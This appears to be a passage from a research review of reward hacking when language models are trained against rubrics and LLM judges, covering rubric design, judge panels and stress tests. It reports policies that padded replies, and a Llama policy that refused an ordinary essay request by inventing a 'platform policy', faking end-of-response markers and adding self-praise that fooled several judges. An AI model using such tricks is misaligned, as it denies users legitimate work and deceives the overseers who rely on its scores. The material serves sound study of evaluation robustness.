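*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows a problem with rewards that add up many small criteria. The researchers edited an untrained model's medical replies and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the most important advice and mentioning more items, as reply B does in the fever example.

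They then trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the criteria. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score under each conversation's own rubric. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the reply clearly states an emergency referral.

| How the criteria become a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Score each criterion and add the points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
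| The same, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Group the criteria, and require every one in a group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Give the whole list one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewrite each group, and add a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same criteria as the second, so this experiment provides causal evidence, unlike the earlier evidence on presence-based criteria. Changing only how the verdicts are combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter replies recovered almost none. The effect was much smaller in science, where grouping the original criteria helped little.

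When a reply must meet every criterion in a group to earn the group's points, isolated fragments earn nothing. If the policy meets criterion *i* with probability p_i, independently of the others, raising p_i increases the expected reward in proportion to the product of the other probabilities in its group. Adding advice about fluids therefore raises the expected reward much only if the reply is likely to meet the group's other criteria. However, if no reply meets all the criteria in a group, the policy learns nothing from that group. When the researchers put all the criteria in one group, every reply got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets that GRPO compared.

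All the trained models still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Even the policy in the last row averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because points from different groups still add up.

The grouped rewards also rely on the judge to notice when one part of a group is missing, which judges often fail to do. A developer could instead ask the judge about each part separately and have a program accept a reply only if the judge accepts every part. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the parts that are present and 10% of those that are missing, and its errors are independent. With three parts, the program would accept 9% of the replies that lack one part, but it would also reject 14% of the complete ones. None of these studies trained a policy this way.

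### Penalising what doesn't belong

If rubrics reward too much content, adding negative criteria might correct this. Ryu and colleagues compared this fix with several others, using the same medical prompts and original model as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 graded the results. *Precision* here is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the original without seeing the rubric.

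| Reward | Criteria met | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria at every step | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
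| Rubric combined with precision (FORK) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria, that every part of the reply should be necessary and every claim correct, hardly helped, probably because a policy that fails both can still earn all the other points. Giving more weight to existing absence-based criteria helped little more. This counts against the simplest version of the imbalance explanation, but the ordinary rubric contains few such criteria, and they may not cover what went wrong.

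Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, makes precision a separate factor that no number of met criteria can replace. With *P* for precision and *C* for the weighted share of criteria met, it is

R = (1 + β²) P C / (β² P + C).

The constant β sets the weight of coverage relative to precision and is 1 in the table. If a reply meets 40% of the criteria and half of its sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.44. Doubling the reply's length with filler lowers the reward to 0.31.

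One unit of credit for each criterion is split equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches a minimum set by a judge. Ten sentences that repeat one fact get a tenth of a unit each, and a sentence that no criterion asks for gets nothing. This would catch both the repeated fact and the Tudor ships in the biographies of Mary I. But it would also treat useful advice as filler if the rubric's writers forgot to ask for it. Such gaps may be common. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for them in HealthBench Professional, and a majority of the models found a missing criterion in 89.1% of the conversations, though the models often disagreed about which rubrics had which faults.

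The comparison overstates FORK's advantage in one respect. Its win rate is only slightly above that of a reward without separate criteria, in which a judge chose between the policy's reply and the original model's. The instructions for both rewards and for the final comparison called for necessary and correct content. FORK's clearer benefit is that it kept more of the rubric's coverage (32.5% compared with 27.5%).

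### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every trick, so some methods add criteria during training. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with an exploitable loophole from rubrics that don't cover a new trick, and argues for updating both. DR Tulu, a system for training research assistants, writes new negative rules when it detects reward hacking, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

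In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, adding criteria at every step raised the win rate from 3.1% to only 10.6%. The new criteria came from comparing the policy's current replies with the original model's. The resulting policy met more criteria than any other, but its replies were almost as long as those from the ordinary rubric. If most of the new criteria also reward content, adding them gives the policy more to include. Targeted negative rules might work better, but the comparison didn't include a method for generating them.

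Updating the rubric also makes the reward harder to interpret. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a run in which the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The reward fell because the rubric had become harder. A developer who changes the criteria therefore needs a fixed test outside training to see whether the policy is improving.

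In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric's text unchanged but randomly ignore some of its criteria at each training step. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one general criterion, such as "well organised", is then rewarded only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark its answers to separate test questions. Late in training, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the score Sonnet gave from 28.2% to 30.1% on hard medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions.

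This slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the research questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. The results come from one run per condition. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies did worse than the ordinary rubric, scoring 27.0% on the medical questions. Yang and colleagues suspect it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

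Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them will usually still raise the score. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and left out whole groups at a time, which raised Sonnet's scores further for all three model sizes they tested.

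## Judges that reason, and panels of judges

In the earlier cases, most of the judges that policies learned to fool worked alone, and several gave a verdict without reasoning first. A developer might therefore try a judge that reasons, or several judges that vote. A stronger judge clearly helped in the medical and science runs, where policies exploited gpt-oss-120b much less than GPT-4o-mini. But a judge that is good enough at the start of training may not remain so. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

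### Small judges that imitate a large one

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard that smaller judges should match. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges. Some judges learned to output only a score. Others also learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's.

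Each judge then supplied the reward for training small policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
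|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.851 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |

Most policies trained with the score-only judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either. The agreement test did not predict which judges would fail. The judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than any other judge did and still failed, while the 4B judge with copied reasoning agreed less than either 14B judge and seemed to succeed.

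The amount of reasoning also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8B judge on reasoning of about 43 tokens per verdict instead of 982, gpt-oss-120b again rated the policies trained with that judge less favourably.

### What the successful policies wrote

With the copied-reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs to find out why.

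One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, citing a "platform policy" that forbade it to write text. It added a line marking the end of its response, and then a note that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Then it made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and 350-word texts.

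gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the response 9 out of 9. Its reasoning was that the request was disallowed, a refusal was therefore correct, and there was no adversarial content. Its prompt included instructions to treat everything between two markers as the response and to give a very low rating to any response designed to win a high score. The policy model used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs the team read. The team rewrote the judge's prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

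The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). It did much worse on hard prompts, scoring 39.1%.

A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It inserted false end-of-text markers and invented extra user requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as real and mark the other response down for missing them. The policy scored this high on hard prompts even though the benchmark tells the judge to write its own answer to those prompts before comparing the two responses.

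### When the measuring judge is fooled too

Checking a policy with a better judge works only if the policy's trick doesn't also fool that judge. The mathematics runs used GPT-4o for this check, and the rubric runs used a three-model panel.

Here the policy fooled all three judges. The training judge gave it nearly the maximum reward, gpt-oss-120b gave it high scores, and GPT-4.1, with a different prompt and a different kind of comparison, preferred it to a much stronger model. A developer who had only these three results would conclude that training had gone very well, even though the user who wanted an essay got a refusal. The roughly 90% on creative writing therefore measures how well the policy persuades GPT-4.1, and is no evidence that it can write.

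Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning if it is to train policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly. But those high ratings may come from shared weaknesses. A judge that copies another model's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so a trick that fools the judge also fools that model. The judges that hadn't copied the reasoning had different weaknesses, and the policies trained with them found tricks that gpt-oss-120b rejected. The experiment can't rule out either explanation.

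It is also uncertain how widely the trick works. Both judges used to measure it, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are OpenAI models from 2025, and a stronger judge from 2026 might notice an invented policy. The benchmark results don't include Gemini 2.5, the other judge that Arena-Hard offers by default. The policies based on Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark.

### A judge's own training target is a proxy

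The judges in this experiment had a training target too. If gpt-oss-120b gave a response the score s and the judge predicted ŝ, the judge's reward in reinforcement learning was

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81.

This rewards agreement with gpt-oss-120b, whether or not gpt-oss-120b is right. A judge that gave the refusal a 9 would get the full reward, because gpt-oss-120b also gave it a 9.

Labels from human experts avoid that problem but can leave another. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to check mathematical proofs. It lists the faults in a proof and then gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, an output in the right format earned

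R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the judge's score and s is the expert's.

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because its fourth step skips a case. The judge also gives it 0.5, but reports a nonexistent division by zero in the second step. The judge still earns the full reward of 1, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the reported faults exist. Shao and colleagues recognised that a judge could earn full reward on flawed proofs while inventing faults.

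They therefore trained a second checker, a *meta-verifier*, to review the criticisms. It assesses whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became a further factor in the judge's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

If the meta-verifier gives the imaginary division by zero a rating of 0, the judge now gets no reward, even though its score matches the expert's. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so some of the gain could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than from better criticisms.

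Like the verifier, the meta-verifier could give the right rating for invented reasons, because Shao and colleagues trained it with the same kind of reward, for matching experts' ratings of the criticisms. This may matter less in practice, because checking a stated fault is easier than finding one.

The same checkers then helped train a model that writes proofs and assesses them itself. The proof's score counts for 76% of the model's reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the judge finds a fatal flaw, the model can still earn 0.24 if its self-assessment reported the flaw, but it earns 0 if it rated the proof as perfect. Self-praise raised the Llama policy's reward, but here it lowers the reward as long as the judge finds the flaw.

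In this case, there is good evidence that the policy really improved. Mathematicians who assessed its best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition earned 118 of 120 points. Training against a judge that reasons can therefore work. Proofs have a clearer standard than essays, and the labels that first trained this judge came from experts instead of another model.

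### How much voting could help

If one judge is wrong too often, several could vote. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of each judge's errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | about 13% |
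| 9 | 2.0% | about 10% |

In the last column, one item in ten fools every judge, and each judge's other errors are independent. Voting removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so adding more judges can't bring the error below 10%. Asking one judge repeatedly has the same limit, and taking the majority of five verdicts from one model did not stop judges from accepting empty answers.

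In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the judges on real panels share their errors. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

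With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% for judges with independent errors in Kohli's simulation, which allowed for some items being harder than others.

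Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Some of the errors are debatable, because on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no answer had the support of half the people.

Reasoning did not make the judges more independent. When Kohli asked them to reason step by step, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94, and its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

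Newer judges are more accurate but share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. If each judge had been wrong 8% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been wrong on 1.8% of the pairs, but it was wrong on 6.7%.

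Adding five small open models and three Gemini models raised the panel to 3.83 effective votes, because the weak judges made different mistakes from the strong ones. But the weak judges also made more mistakes, and the majority's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The number of effective votes describes how much independent evidence a panel provides, but doesn't by itself predict how often the majority is right.

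Shared errors can also make a benchmark result look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 prompts, a developer might count the results as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting this way produced a statistically significant difference between two sets of responses, while a test based on the 100 prompts did not.

### Weighting the votes

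A developer who knows which judges share errors could give their agreement less weight. Kohli tried two ways of doing this on four datasets. One estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, and the other uses correct labels to choose weights that offset the correlations between judges.

| Dataset | Simple majority | Weighted by estimated error rates | Weighted to offset correlations | Best single judge | Predicted if errors were independent |
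|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The first three datasets test inferences between sentences, and in RewardBench the judge picks the better of two responses. Allowing for correlations helped on three datasets and hurt on the fourth. On all but MNLI, the best single judge beat every form of voting, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that judge.

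Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had better results. Their model gives the probability of a set of votes J₁, …, J_K, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, as

P(votes | y) ∝ exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where y records whether the correct verdict is yes or no and the second sum covers each pair of judges once. The number h_j reflects how readily judge j says yes, and W_jk how strongly judges j and k tend to say yes together. If the W values are the same for good and bad work, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If they differ, the combination of votes carries information of its own. Suppose two judges rarely both accept a response unless it praises itself. A yes from either one is then evidence of good work, but a yes from both may be evidence of bad work, and no weighted vote can express that.

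They proved that a method assuming independent errors can keep making a fixed share of mistakes however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. In those cases, the best possible rule makes almost no mistakes once there are enough judges. With six judges on three real tasks (relevance, toxicity and summaries), their method beat the standard ones.

No single method seems to work everywhere. Hossain and colleagues found that one filter suited errors shared by most judges and another suited errors confined to a few. When they trained a program on a small set of trusted examples to choose a method, it picked simple majority voting on all eight factuality datasets.

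Another way to combine opinions is to check objections instead of counting votes. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues had their judge analyse each one many times and had the meta-verifier review every reported fault. A proof got a low score if enough of the harshest analyses survived the review, even when most of the others had found nothing wrong. If each analysis has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about 4% of the time, while a majority vote would almost always miss it. But all the analyses came from one model, so if that model can't recognise a flaw, all 64 would miss it and the proof would enter the training data as correct.

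### Training against a panel

These ways of weighting votes rely on errors that judges make on existing work. A policy in training can look for new ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against four small models: the policy's own model, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward was the average log-probability these judges gave to the answer "Yes". It was smoother than the reward from one judge, and accuracy on primary-school arithmetic improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so using judges from four different organisations did not prevent reward hacking.

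The policy can raise an average score by fooling only one judge. Requiring every judge to accept would prevent this, but it would also reject more good work. It would not stop a trick that works on every judge, such as the refusals, which fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

Judges can also share doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared by several judges became a refusal in the model trained on their verdicts, and that using a jury did not remove it. The paper calls this amplification, where a difference of degree in the judge becomes a rule in the trained model.

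### Changing the form and keeping the content

If other judges can't be relied on to expose a trick, a developer can test for it by changing the response and scoring it again. The Evaluator Stress Test (2026) changes a response's form while keeping its content. A large change in the score suggests that the judge was responding to form.

Gupta and Joshi cite a result that shows what such a test can find. Researchers trained a policy against a model that scores the individual steps of a solution, then rephrased the policy's responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. If training had raised the reward from 0.40 to 0.70, for example, the rephrased responses would have scored about 0.57.

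A judge can be right to give a rewrite a lower score, because form is part of a poem's quality and a clumsy rewrite can make a clear explanation worse. Someone also has to check that each rewrite kept the content, and if a language model does this, its errors can affect the results.

A stable score is harder to interpret. Rephrased refusals from the Llama policy would still contain an invented policy and a claim that the refusal is correct, and the judge might well accept them again. The result would depend on whether the test's designer treated the self-praise as form and removed it, or as content and kept it. False statements, such as the customer-service agent's claim about the refund, are a more basic limit because any faithful rewrite preserves them.
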